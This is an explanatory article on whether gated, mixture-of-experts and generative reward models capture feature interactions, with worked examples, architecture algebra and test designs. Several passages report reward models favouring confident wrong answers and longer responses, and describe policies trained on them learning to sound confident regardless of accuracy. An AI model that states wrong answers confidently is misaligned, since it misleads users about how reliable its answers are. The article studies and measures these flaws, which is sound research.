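# Generative and context-gated reward models: do they capture feature interactions or only add capacity?

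## What does it mean for a reward model to miss an interaction?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and scores the response. Developers use it in place of human judgment when they train a language model, because training requires a score for every answer the language model generates, and people can compare only a limited number by hand. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two further uses, which are picking the best of several candidate answers and filtering machine-written training data. In each case, anything people value that the score doesn't reflect has no influence on the result.

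How much a feature improves a response depends on the context, and a score can miss this. For example, a confident tone improves a correct answer but makes a wrong one more harmful, and detail helps a specialist but confuses a child. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one feature changes with the value of another.

### From pairs of responses to a single score

The training data for a reward model usually consist of prompts, each with two responses and a label recording which response a person preferred. The Bradley-Terry model turns scores into predictions of those labels. For a prompt $x$ and responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it sets

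$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, it minimises the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Only the gaps matter, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

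The usual way to build $r$, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) lays it out, is to take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and attach a linear layer that produces one number:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot f(x,y).$$

Here $f(x,y)$ is the vector that the language model (the backbone) computes from the prompt and response together, and $w$ is the list of learned weights in the linear layer, called the scalar head. The scalar head is linear in the entries of $f$, but each entry is a complicated function of the text and could in principle respond to the combination "confident and wrong". A scalar head therefore does not rule out interactions, though a trained model may not have learned the right ones.

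### Two examples

A score is additive when it is a sum of separate feature effects. Some reward functions are additive on purpose. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) combines measurable outcomes, such as a trip's duration and cost, in a weighted sum, partly because weights in a sum are easier to interpret and fit. Any nonlinearity must then be built into the definitions of the outcomes.

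*How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) defines an interaction among several features as whatever prevents a function from being written as a sum of parts that each leave out one of the features. For two features with two values each, the interaction can be calculated from the function's four outputs. It is the effect of the first feature at one value of the second, minus its effect at the other value. This difference of differences is zero for any additive score.

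Suppose the value of an answer depends on whether it is correct and on whether it is hedged or confident:

| | Hedged | Confident | Effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Wrong | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The interaction is $(3-1)-(-3-0) = 5$. An additive scorer gives some points for correctness and $\beta$ points for confidence. Because $\beta$ has to be the same in both rows, no choice of weights ranks both pairs correctly. A positive $\beta$ puts the confident wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, a negative $\beta$ puts the hedged correct answer above the confident correct one, and a $\beta$ of zero ties both pairs, which amounts to guessing.

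Which pair an additive scorer gets wrong depends on the mix of correct and wrong answers in the training data. Suppose annotators compare hedged and confident versions of the same answer, and choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They then prefer the confident version 88% of the time when the answer is correct and 5% of the time when it is wrong. An additive scorer can only fit the average of these preferences, so the fitted $\beta$ is positive once correct answers make up more than about 54% of the comparisons. At 80%, $\beta$ is about 0.9, and the scorer predicts that people will choose the confident version of a wrong answer 71% of the time. More data with the same mix would make that estimate more precise but would not move it toward the true 5%.

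The second example moves one of the features into the prompt:

| | Brief | Detailed | Effect of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert asks | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| A child asks | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The interaction is $(3-1)-(1-3) = 4$, and an additive scorer fails for the same reason, since it must favour detail for both askers or for neither. It is in one respect worse off than before, because its closest fit to these four numbers is flat. Both lengths average 2, and so do both askers, so all the variation in the expert-and-child table is interaction. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the best additive fit from reward functions fitted to museum data, with distances to exhibits as the features, and treats the remainder as interaction.

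The two examples also differ in what people can compare. Correctness and confidence both belong to the response, so all four answers in the first table could be replies to one question, and an annotator could rank any of them against any other. This is a response-response interaction. In the second table, a prompt-response interaction, a comparison never crosses from one row to the other, because both candidates answer the same person. That has a consequence for what the prompt can contribute. Add to the score any term $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone, and it cancels:

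$$[r(x,y_1) + c(x)] - [r(x,y_2) + c(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma. In a second lemma, they state that a term that depends only on the prompt also leaves the best policy (the language model under training) unchanged. A reward model could therefore recognise that a child is asking, give every reply two extra points, and still rank the replies exactly as it would for an expert. A prompt affects a ranking only through its interactions with features of the response, so a reward model that lacks these interactions is context-blind.

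In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) use training data that an additive scorer could not fit. They take two answers to a question, attach them to an unrelated question, and label the new pair a tie. Fitting this data requires a large score gap between the answers for the original question and no gap for the unrelated one, but an additive scorer keeps the gap the same for every question.

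Both examples are severe because the effect changes sign. If confidence instead added 1 point to wrong answers and 3 to correct ones, the features would still interact, but an additive scorer could get every ranking right. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* explains the general point from measurement theory that some order-preserving change of scale will remove any interaction whose lines do not cross on a graph. Conversely, according to *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, when the environment flips the sign of a gene's effect, the flip persists on every scale. A missing interaction term makes a wrong ranking unavoidable only in these crossing cases, but milder interactions still matter for reward models because Bradley-Terry probabilities depend on the size of the gaps between scores and policy training averages the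 scores.

### What happens to a policy trained on the score

Training with a reward model pushes the policy towards responses with a high expected score. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) notes that as the policy changes during training, the reward model has to score responses further and further from its own training data.

Using the values in the first table, if the policy has a probability $p$ of being right about a question, a confident answer has an expected value of $3p - 3(1-p) = 6p - 3$ and a hedged one has an expected value of $p$. The two are equal at $p = 0.6$, so a policy trained on the true values should learn to sound confident above 60% and hedge below it. With an additive score, the advantage of confidence is $\beta$ at every $p$, so there is no threshold. If $\beta$ is positive, the policy learns to sound confident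 on every question, including those it has a 30% chance of getting right, where a confident answer has an expected value of −1.2 and a hedged one 0.3. If $\beta$ is negative, it learns to hedge even when it knows the answer. The policy may well become more accurate in either case, because the score still rewards correctness, but it has no incentive to match its tone to its accuracy.

A hand-written reward can include the missing dependence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer, so abstaining is the better choice when confidence is below $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is 50% for $\lambda = 1$ and 99% for $\lambda = 100$. This reward requires knowing which answers are correct, but a reward model is most useful when the correct answers aren't known.

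Learned reward models behave much like the additive scorer with a positive $\beta$. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, appended a random confidence score, either 7 to 10 or 0 to 3, to copies of the same response. The reward models they tested consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had preferred or rejected the response. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether five reward models follow the order in the first table: correct and direct, then correct and hedged, then wrong and hedged, then wrong and direct. On grade-school mathematics, one of the strongest models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the hedged wrong answer above the direct wrong answer in only 0.7% of cases. It ranked even a hedged *correct* answer above a direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. The one exception across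 the five models and four datasets was a model from the Allen Institute for AI, which favoured the hedged wrong answer 62.6% of the time on general-knowledge questions.

A wrong ranking does not prove that these models lack the interaction, because it has other possible causes. The model may fail to detect that the answer is wrong. That probably explains some of the errors, but it is unlikely to explain a rate of 0.7%, because the same model ranked the correct answer above an incorrect one about 75% of the time in a separate test on similar problems. The interaction may also be present but outweighed by a large general bonus for confidence. For example, if both confident answers in the first table scored 4 points higher, the interaction would still be 5, but the confident wrong answer would beat the hedged wrong one by 1 to 0.

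Another experiment by Fein and colleagues points towards the general bonus. They removed from the backbone's final vector the single direction that best separates hedged from direct phrasing. The Skywork model then scored the hedged wrong answer higher than the direct one 60.2% of the time. Where it could distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones, it scored the direct version of the correct answer higher 59.9% of the time. Both pairs were now in the right order more often than not, which would be odd if the score had contained only a fixed bonus.

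The problem may also lie in the labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators may themselves reward confidence in a wrong answer, and no reward model can learn a preference from comparisons that do not contain it. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of finished language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Rewarding confidence whether or not the answer is right would produce this pattern, but the study did not test whether reward models were the cause.

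### Three remedies, and what would count as success

Researchers have proposed three changes to how a reward model scores. The first scores named objectives, such as helpfulness and safety, separately and uses a gate, a small network that reads the prompt, to set their weights. The second, a mixture of experts, also uses a gate, but this gate combines several scoring heads, called experts, whose roles nobody fixes in advance. The third uses a language model as a generative reward model and has it write an assessment of the response before giving its verdict.

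Each of these designs could let the value of one feature depend on another, and the algebra of each design determines which dependences it can express. Each may also add parameters, training data or computation, any of which could raise a reward model's accuracy without supplying the missing interaction term. For example, a larger backbone might be better at spotting wrong answers, so it would choose the correct answer over the wrong one more often and its benchmark score would rise. But if it gives every answer the same bonus for confidence, it will still rank the confident wrong answer above the hedged wrong one.

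The reverse can happen too. Leng and colleagues kept the scalar head and changed the data. They fine-tuned an existing reward model on pairs in which high confidence wins for preferred responses and low confidence wins for rejected ones, which is the crossing pattern of the first table written out as training examples. Afterwards the model scored rejected responses higher when they came with low confidence. They also tried leaving the reward model alone and adding a product to its score during policy training,

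$$2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5),$$

where $\hat r$ is the score of the response without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of such scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. For a response one point above average, a stated confidence of 0.9 adds 0.8. For a response one point below average it subtracts 0.8. This is an interaction term in a single line, and it needs no gate, no experts and no written reasoning.

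When one of the three remedies beats an ordinary scalar head, it may have captured an interaction that the scalar head missed, or it may only have added capacity, meaning whatever a model gains from more parameters or computation regardless of interactions. Telling these apart requires tests that hold the responses fixed while the context changes, and comparisons between models that share a backbone and training data, because average benchmark accuracy doesn't distinguish them.

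## Which interactions can each architecture represent?

The backbone of an ordinary reward model can combine features before the scalar head, which weakens the case for changing the architecture to capture interactions. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) make this point about the backbone to defend their own design in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. Their model turns the final vector into a list of non-negative factors, pushes most of them towards zero, and scores a response with a weighted sum of the rest. They argue that a weighted sum is not too simple for human preferences, because the backbone can capture intricate and non-monotonic interactions before that last step. They add that standard reward models also end in a linear layer.

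They are right, and it takes very little machinery. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that alternate attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with feed-forward layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, write a feed-forward layer as a linear map, then the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, then another linear map. A single ReLU is enough for the confidence example. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $h$ be 1 for a confident tone and 0 for a hedged one. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(c+h-1)$ is 1 only if the answer is both correct and confident, so it equals the product $ch$, and

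$$r = c - 3h + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c+h-1)$$

gives all four values in the confidence table. The head is still linear, with weights 1, −3 and 5. The detail example works the same way, with a ReLU that responds to "an expert asks and the reply is detailed".

### What a model can represent and what it learns

Many functions fit the same preference labels about equally well, and training may produce one that lacks the interaction. If longer answers are usually better in the training data, a model can predict most of the labels by rewarding length regardless of context, and the exceptions provide little training signal for learning a subtler rule.

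The experiments of Duan and colleagues illustrate the gap. They trained a plain Bradley-Terry model on 40,000 comparisons, with a two-billion-parameter backbone, and tested it on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. There the worse answer in each pair is deliberately longer and better formatted. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.488 with length, and it chose the better answer only 33.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the easy part it scored 76.4%. With their own final layer on the same backbone and data, the correlation with length fell to 0.123, although accuracy on the hard part rose by only 2.7 percentage points. The new layer hardly changes which functions the model can represent, so the drop in correlation probably reflects what training found. (A length bias is a general bonus, like the bonus for confidence, so these numbers don't show that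 an interaction was absent.)

The final vector can also lose information. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that if the backbone maps two responses to the same vector, every head must give them the same score. They call the resulting error the embedding loss. This matters most when developers freeze the backbone and train only the layers above it, because a frozen backbone cannot learn to compute new products of features. The trained layers must then supply any missing interactions, and which ones they can supply depends on the operations they use.

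### Fixed weights on named objectives

The simplest structure above the backbone scores several named objectives and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y).$$

Raising the score on objective $k$ by one point always adds $w_k$ to the sum, whatever the other scores are, so the sum is additive in its objectives. If the objectives are correctness and assertiveness, the sum is the additive scorer from the confidence example, which cannot rank both pairs correctly.

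A weighted sum of objective scores need not be additive in the features of the text. If one objective is "calibration" and raters marked down confident errors, its score already contains the interaction between confidence and correctness, and the weighted sum keeps it. The choice of objectives therefore determines, in effect, which interactions the sum can express.

When the objective scores are themselves linear in the final vector, fixed weights add nothing to a scalar head. This is the case in ArmoRM, the model of Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, which predicts 19 objectives with a linear layer on a frozen backbone. Write $u_k$ for the weights that produce objective $k$. Then

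$$\sum_k w_k\,\big(u_k \cdot f(x,y)\big) = \Big(\sum_k w_k u_k\Big)\cdot f(x,y),$$

and the bracket is one list of weights, that is, one scalar head. It is a restricted one, because it has to be a blend of the 19 given lists, while an ordinary scalar head can use any list. What developers gain from the objectives is a score they can inspect by name. Wang and colleagues themselves call fixed weights too rigid. Their example is that safety should count heavily when a prompt invites unsafe answers and much less when a student asks for help with maths.

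### What a gate adds

A gate makes the weights depend on the prompt:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k g_k(x)\, r_k(x,y).$$

The gap between two responses to the same prompt becomes

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,\big[r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big].$$

The gate's weights can change the ranking because they multiply differences between the responses, whereas a bonus that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

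Two objectives are enough for the detail example, and neither needs to depend on who is asking. Suppose thoroughness scores a brief reply 1 and a detailed reply 3, while simplicity scores them 3 and 1. With weight $g$ on thoroughness and $1-g$ on simplicity, the detailed reply scores higher by $2g - 2(1-g) = 4g - 2$. A gate that sets $g = 1$ for experts and $g = 0$ for children reproduces the table exactly. To reproduce only the rankings, $g$ just has to be above one half for experts and below it for children.

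The same gate can't represent the interaction in the confidence example. All four answers reply to one question, so each score is a weighted sum with the same weights. If the objectives are correctness and assertiveness, a confident tone adds the same amount to a right answer as to a wrong one. A bigger gate doesn't help, since its output is still one list of weights per prompt.

A gate could still improve the policy's behaviour here. With the values in the table, being confident adds $5p - 3$ on average to the value of an answer that has probability $p$ of being right. Suppose the gate can roughly estimate $p$ from the question, as the policy's accuracy on it, and sets the net bonus for confidence to $5p - 3$. If the policy has no better information about its own accuracy, it then has the correct incentive, which is to hedge below 60% and be confident above it. But on every question above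 60%, the score would still rank a confident wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, so it would mislead anyone who uses it to pick the best of several answers. The gate's estimate of $p$ would also go out of date as the policy improves.

A gated sum can rank all four answers correctly only if one of its heads already encodes the combination, for example by scoring 1 only for answers that are both correct and confident. The interaction then comes from that head and the backbone beneath it. A plain scalar head could use the same combination if the final vector contains it.

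### Non-negative weights and opposing heads

Most gates end in a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into non-negative weights that sum to 1. These weights can shrink an objective's influence to zero but can't reverse it, so a response that scores higher than another on every objective gets the higher reward for every prompt. Suppose the objectives are helpfulness, correctness and thoroughness, and a detailed reply scores higher than a brief one on all three. Then no gate setting can give the brief reply the higher reward, even when the reader is a child.

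Reversal requires an opposing head, one whose score rises when the other's falls. Simplicity opposed thoroughness in the detail example. In the confidence example, the bonus $5p - 3$ is negative for hard questions, so the gate needs a caution objective alongside assertiveness. With caution equal to $1 - h$, the whole confidence table can be written as

$$r = c + 3(1-h) + 5ch - 3,$$

where the weights on correctness, caution and the combined objective are all positive and the constant makes no difference to any comparison.

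Wang and colleagues ran into the sign problem with verbosity. Most of their objective scores rise with verbosity, and non-negative weights would pass this bias to the final score. They therefore subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective, chosen so that the result is uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This manually adds a negative weight on verbosity. However, the multiples are the same for every prompt, so the subtraction corrects an average bias and does not by itself let length count in a reply's favour for one asker and against it for another.

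### When the gate stops mattering

Mixture-of-experts reward models use the same formula but leave the experts unnamed. In the version that *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) describes, the experts are linear heads on a shared backbone, the gate is a network with one hidden layer, and the reward is the weighted average of the experts' scores. Collecting terms as before gives

$$r(x,y) = \Big(\sum_k g_k(x)\, u_k\Big)\cdot f(x,y),$$

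which is a scalar head whose weights move with the prompt. On a frozen backbone this is a real addition, because it multiplies features of the prompt by entries of the final vector, and a scalar head on the same vector cannot form those products. If the backbone is free to learn, it could form them itself, so the gate may make the interaction easier to learn but is not the only way to represent it.

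If the gate gives every prompt the same weights, the bracket is constant and the model collapses to a single scalar head, however many experts it has. The same happens if the gate's weights vary by prompt but the experts have all learned the same weights.

A gate that changes only slightly between contexts represents the interaction weakly. In the detail example, suppose $g$ is 0.55 for experts and 0.45 for children. The model ranks the replies correctly for both groups, but the reward gap between the replies is only 0.2, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that an expert will choose the detailed reply 55% of the time. The true values imply 88%. The architecture alone doesn't determine how much a trained gate changes, so this has to be measured.

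A constant gate collapses the experts into a single head only if they are linear. If each expert is a nonlinear network, the constant gate averages several different networks, and that average may well be more accurate than one head. That gain would come from added capacity, since the gate's weights no longer vary with the prompt.

### Other ways to combine experts

A gated sum is additive for any one prompt because the experts' scores are added and the gate depends only on the prompt. Some designs drop one of these conditions.

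*PrefMoE* (2026) drops the first, because its gate takes as input the trajectory being scored, which is an agent's sequence of states and actions. A text version could use the response as input and give more weight to an expert that rewards confidence when the answer is right, and to one that rewards caution when it is wrong. This would fully solve the confidence example if the gate can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

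Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, drop the second. They extend direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and they define the combined reward of several experts as

$$r(x,y) = \log \sum_k w_k(x)\, e^{r_k(x,y)}.$$

This is a smooth version of taking the highest expert score, and it can produce an interaction from experts that have none. Take an expert A that scores $6c + 2h - 5$ and an expert B that scores $-3h$. Each is additive in correctness and confidence. Give both a weight of one half for every prompt, so that the gate contributes nothing:

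| Answer | Expert A | Expert B | Average | Smooth maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, hedged | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Correct, confident | 3 | −3 | 0 | 2.31 |
| Wrong, hedged | −5 | 0 | −2.5 | −0.69 |
| Wrong, confident | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3.00 |

Under the average, confidence lowers the score by half a point, whether the answer is right or wrong. Under the smooth maximum, it raises the score of the correct answer by 1.69 and lowers the score of the wrong one by 2.31. Expert A dominates the score of correct answers and expert B matters mainly for wrong ones, so which expert counts most in effect depends on the response. Bohne and colleagues did not test for this kind of interaction. They trained a small language model to write film and book reviews.

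They also describe a rule that averages the experts' predicted probabilities instead of their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sum_k w_k(x)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x,y_1) - r_k(x,y_2)\big).$$

*Beyond Routing Weights* (2026) uses the same expression to train a mixture-of-experts reward model. If every expert is additive, this expression can't make the preference for confidence depend on correctness, even though it looks more flexible than a weighted sum. Each expert gives the same score gap between the confident and hedged versions of an answer whether the answer is right or wrong, so the averaged probability is the same too. However, the expression can represent a cycle of preferences, which no single score can, as discussed at the end of this section.

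### What written reasoning adds

A generative reward model that reasons before scoring first generates a trace $z$, so its verdict depends on $f(x,y,z)$, whereas a scalar head uses only $f(x,y)$. In the confidence example, the model might first write that the answer is wrong and then treat the confident tone as a fault, because it generates each step conditioned on the earlier text. The effects of features don't have to be additive in this process, so a trace can express dependences between two features of a response as easily as dependences on the prompt.

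For two simple features that is no advantage, since one ReLU already does the job. The advantage lies in serial computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and however long the input is, a scalar head must produce its score after one pass through them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied what changes when a transformer can write intermediate text and read it back, which lets each written token act as a kind of memory for the next step. Their results depend on how the number of written steps grows with the length $n$ of the input:

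- With no written steps, earlier work had shown that transformers solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, using gates that include majority votes.
- With a number of steps proportional to $\log n$, they stay within the problems that a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help.
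- With a number of steps proportional to $n$, they can simulate any finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one at a time and updates one of finitely many states.
- With a polynomial number of steps, they solve exactly the problems in P, those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The proof behind the gains uses each written token to carry out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proved that for any well-behaved step budget $r(n)$ of at least the input length $n$, and any $\varepsilon > 0$, raising the budget to $r(n)^{1+\varepsilon}$ lets transformers solve problems they could not solve before. The method does not cover budgets that grow more slowly than $n$.

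Suppose a response states which of five cups hides a ball after a long series of swaps, and the reward model has to decide whether it is right. A finite-state machine with five states can track the ball. If TC⁰ is smaller than the next standard class, NC¹, as complexity theorists believe but have not proved, no fixed-depth transformer can track it through arbitrarily many swaps without writing down intermediate steps. Writing down the ball's position after each swap makes this possible. Checking a long proof and tracing a program are serial tasks of the same kind.

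This is why the theory is more relevant to hard judgments than to simple interactions. In the confidence example, the product $ch$ is easy to compute once $c$ is known, but finding $c$ may take many steps. If the backbone cannot work out whether the answer is correct, neither a ReLU nor a gate can make the value of confidence depend on correctness. A trace that determines whether the answer is correct makes the interaction possible. But a trace that only detects errors would also raise accuracy on hard mathematics, as might a larger backbone.

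The theorems are limited evidence about real reward models because they concern what some setting of the weights could compute as inputs grow without bound, not whether training would produce that setting. They also assume an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified normalisation step. Intermediate steps add serial computation to the judgment only if the model writes them before its verdict. A model that gives its verdict in a single token, or explains it afterwards, uses no more serial computation to reach it than a scalar head on the same backbone.

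### Cyclic preferences are a different problem

Some preferences defeat every scalar score, with or without interactions. Dong and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses. Annotators prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, $y_2$ to $y_3$, and $y_3$ to $y_1$, each with probability 2/3. Whatever scores the responses get, the gaps around the circle cancel:

$$[r(y_1)-r(y_2)] + [r(y_2)-r(y_3)] + [r(y_3)-r(y_1)] = 0.$$

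Under the Bradley-Terry model, a probability of 2/3 requires a gap of $\log 2$, about 0.69, so the three gaps would have to sum to about 2.08. The best possible scores are equal for all the responses and predict 50% for each pair.

A better reward function $r$ fixes a missing interaction, but no $r$ can represent a preference cycle, because $r$ gives each response its own number. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward matching the majority's choices exists exactly when those choices are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

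A cycle can also arise from pooling annotators whose individual preferences are simple. Suppose three annotators rank three responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Each ranking is consistent, yet two of the three annotators prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *REBEL* (2024) traces cycles to this kind of pooling across groups, and also to people who judge different pairs on different features.

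A richer backbone can make preference cycles more visible. In Dong and colleagues' example, responses $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ have two binary features, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) respectively. A backbone that keeps only the first feature cannot distinguish $y_1$ from $y_3$, so it predicts 50% where annotators favour $y_3$ by two to one. A backbone that keeps both features can distinguish all three responses, but no score can fit their cyclic preferences. Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error is exactly the sum of the embedding loss and an agreement cost, which measures how far the preferences are from fitting any score. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real preference datasets, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation became finer, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

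Preferences can have a cyclic component even when they don't form a cycle. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits a set of paired preferences into a linear part, which scores can reproduce, and a cyclic part, which they can't. Suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C, and 1 for A over C. Scores can rank the three correctly but can't match all the probabilities, because a gap of 2 between A and B and another of 2 between B and C force a gap of 4 between A and C. This resembles the case of interactions that don't change sign, where the order is also right but the sizes of the preferences are wrong.

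Models that compare two responses directly can represent cycles. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on one whose pairwise score changes sign when the responses are swapped but need not be computed from a separate score for each response. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) gives a simple case in which each response is an angle and the pairwise score is the sine of the difference between two angles. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle, each with a score of 0.87 against the next. A generative reward model that reads both responses together can also represent cycles, although it can produce them by mistake too. The mixture that averages the experts' probabilities can represent cycles as well. If three equally weighted experts each assign probabilities near 1 to the preferences of a different annotator, the mixture predicts about 2/3 for each preference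 in the cycle. Averaging the same experts' scores instead produces a three-way tie if each expert spaces its scores evenly.

Some cycles are interactions with a context that is missing from the model's input. If the prompt identified which of the three annotators was asking, a score could represent each annotator's preferences, and a gate could switch between three experts. Bohne and colleagues allow for this with a gate that takes information about the user as well as the prompt. If neither input identifies the annotator, the pooled preferences remain cyclic and the gate cannot select the right expert.

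## How can a captured interaction be told from extra capacity?

A higher benchmark average does not distinguish a captured interaction from extra capacity, because the right choice in most benchmark pairs does not depend on an interaction. Suppose it does in one pair in ten, and a reward model gets half of those pairs and 80% of the others right, for an average of 77%. A new architecture that captures the interaction perfectly would raise the average to 82%. An architecture that still gets only half of the interaction pairs right would reach the same average by getting 85.6% of the others right.

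New architectures usually bring something that could improve the ordinary pairs. ArmoRM, for example, learns from ratings on 19 objectives, while an ordinary reward model learns only from choices between two responses. A mixture of experts has more parameters than a single head, and a judge that writes a reasoning trace does far more computation per verdict. A matched comparison, in which both models share a backbone and training data, removes some of these explanations. Other tests remove more:

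| Test | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Score the same responses under contexts that favour different ones (a crossed design) | The model only got better at spotting generally good responses |
| Give every prompt the average gate weights, or another prompt's weights | The experts produce the gain whatever the gate does |
| Train a single head of equal size | Any extra parameters would have produced the gain |
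| Remove one expert | The expert has no influence on the verdicts |
| Run the same judge without a trace | The judge's weights or training data produce the gain |
| Swap the trace for another one | Any text of that length would have done |

### Crossed designs and what a context-blind scorer gets

The simplest crossed design has two responses and two contexts, and the better response changes with the context. For example, a brief reply and a detailed one might be compared once for an expert and once for a child. A context-blind scorer ranks the replies the same way both times, so it gets exactly 50% of the pairs right, however good it is at judging responses in general.

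*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses four responses and four prompts, with each prompt favouring a different response. Language models answered the same request in four styles that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure, and then wrote a prompt to suit each answer. For a request to define armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to give teenagers at a safety workshop.

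Each prompt gives three comparisons, between the best response and each of the others, so there are 12 comparisons. A context-blind scorer ranks the four responses the same way for every prompt. It gets all three comparisons right for the prompt where its top-ranked response is best, two where its second is best, one where its third is best and none where its last is best, which makes 6 out of 12, or 50%. Its top-ranked response is best for one of the four prompts, so it picks the best response 25% of the time. With $n$ responses and $n$ prompts, the baselines are 50% for comparisons and $1/n$ for picking the best response.

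Averages can't distinguish a model that ignores the context from an erratic one, because random guessing gives the same averages. Two other measures can. *PairPref* (2026) offers an assistant the same four replies in two situations, one where a user's standing preference should guide the answer and one where the assistant should set it aside, and counts a success only if the assistant chooses correctly in both. An assistant that ignores the situation picks the same reply twice and never succeeds. Zhou and Li also word each prompt in three ways and measure how often the full ranking stays the same. A scorer that ignores the context gives the same ranking every time.

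| Measure | Context-blind scorer | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs right, in either design | 50% | 50% |
| Both contexts right, two responses | 0% | 25% |
| Both contexts right, four responses | 0% | 6% |
| Best of four picked, four prompts | 25% | 25% |
| Same ranking of four for three wordings | 100% | 0.2% |

These baselines hold only if the test includes every context equally often. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* tested reward models on pairs where the better response depends on which attribute the user wants. A single-head model trained on general preferences was right 85.9% of the time when the attribute was factual accuracy and 18.5% of the time when it was creativity, so either figure alone would be badly misleading about how well the model follows context. The baselines also assume no ties. Zhou and Li count a tie as an error, so a judge that gives whole-number marks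 can score below 50% if its marks often tie.

A model's choices may also change with the context for no good reason. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures how often changing the context reverses a language model's preferred action, and warns that many reversals may reflect unstable preferences. If a model is close to 50:50 on a question, almost any edit to the prompt can reverse its choice. A better test therefore counts reversals in the right direction and compares them with the reversals that rewording alone produces.

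An accuracy of 50% also does not prove that the interaction is absent, because a general bonus for detail can outweigh it. If a reward model scores the detailed reply 5 points higher than the brief one for an expert and 1 point higher for a child, it gets half the pairs right, but the two gaps differ by 4 points, as they do in the true values. Where the scores are available, the difference between the gaps is worth reporting along with the accuracy.

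If a model does well on a crossed design, it has captured an interaction, but the interaction may come from the backbone, a gate or a reasoning trace. Researchers have to disable one component at a time to find out which.

### Disabling the gate or an expert

Let $\bar g_k$ be the average weight that a gate gives to expert $k$ across all prompts. The gated score then splits into two sums:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_k \bar g_k\, r_k(x,y) + \sum_k \big(g_k(x) - \bar g_k\big)\, r_k(x,y).$$

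The first sum is an ungated average of the experts. The second contains everything the gate adds by responding to the prompt, and it disappears when the gate is held constant at $\bar g$. In the detail example, suppose the gate gives thoroughness a weight of 1 when an expert asks and 0 when a child asks. If both ask equally often, the average weight is one half, and holding the gate at that average makes the brief and detailed replies tie for everyone. If a real mixture loses nothing when its gate is held constant, its gain did not come from matching weights to prompts.

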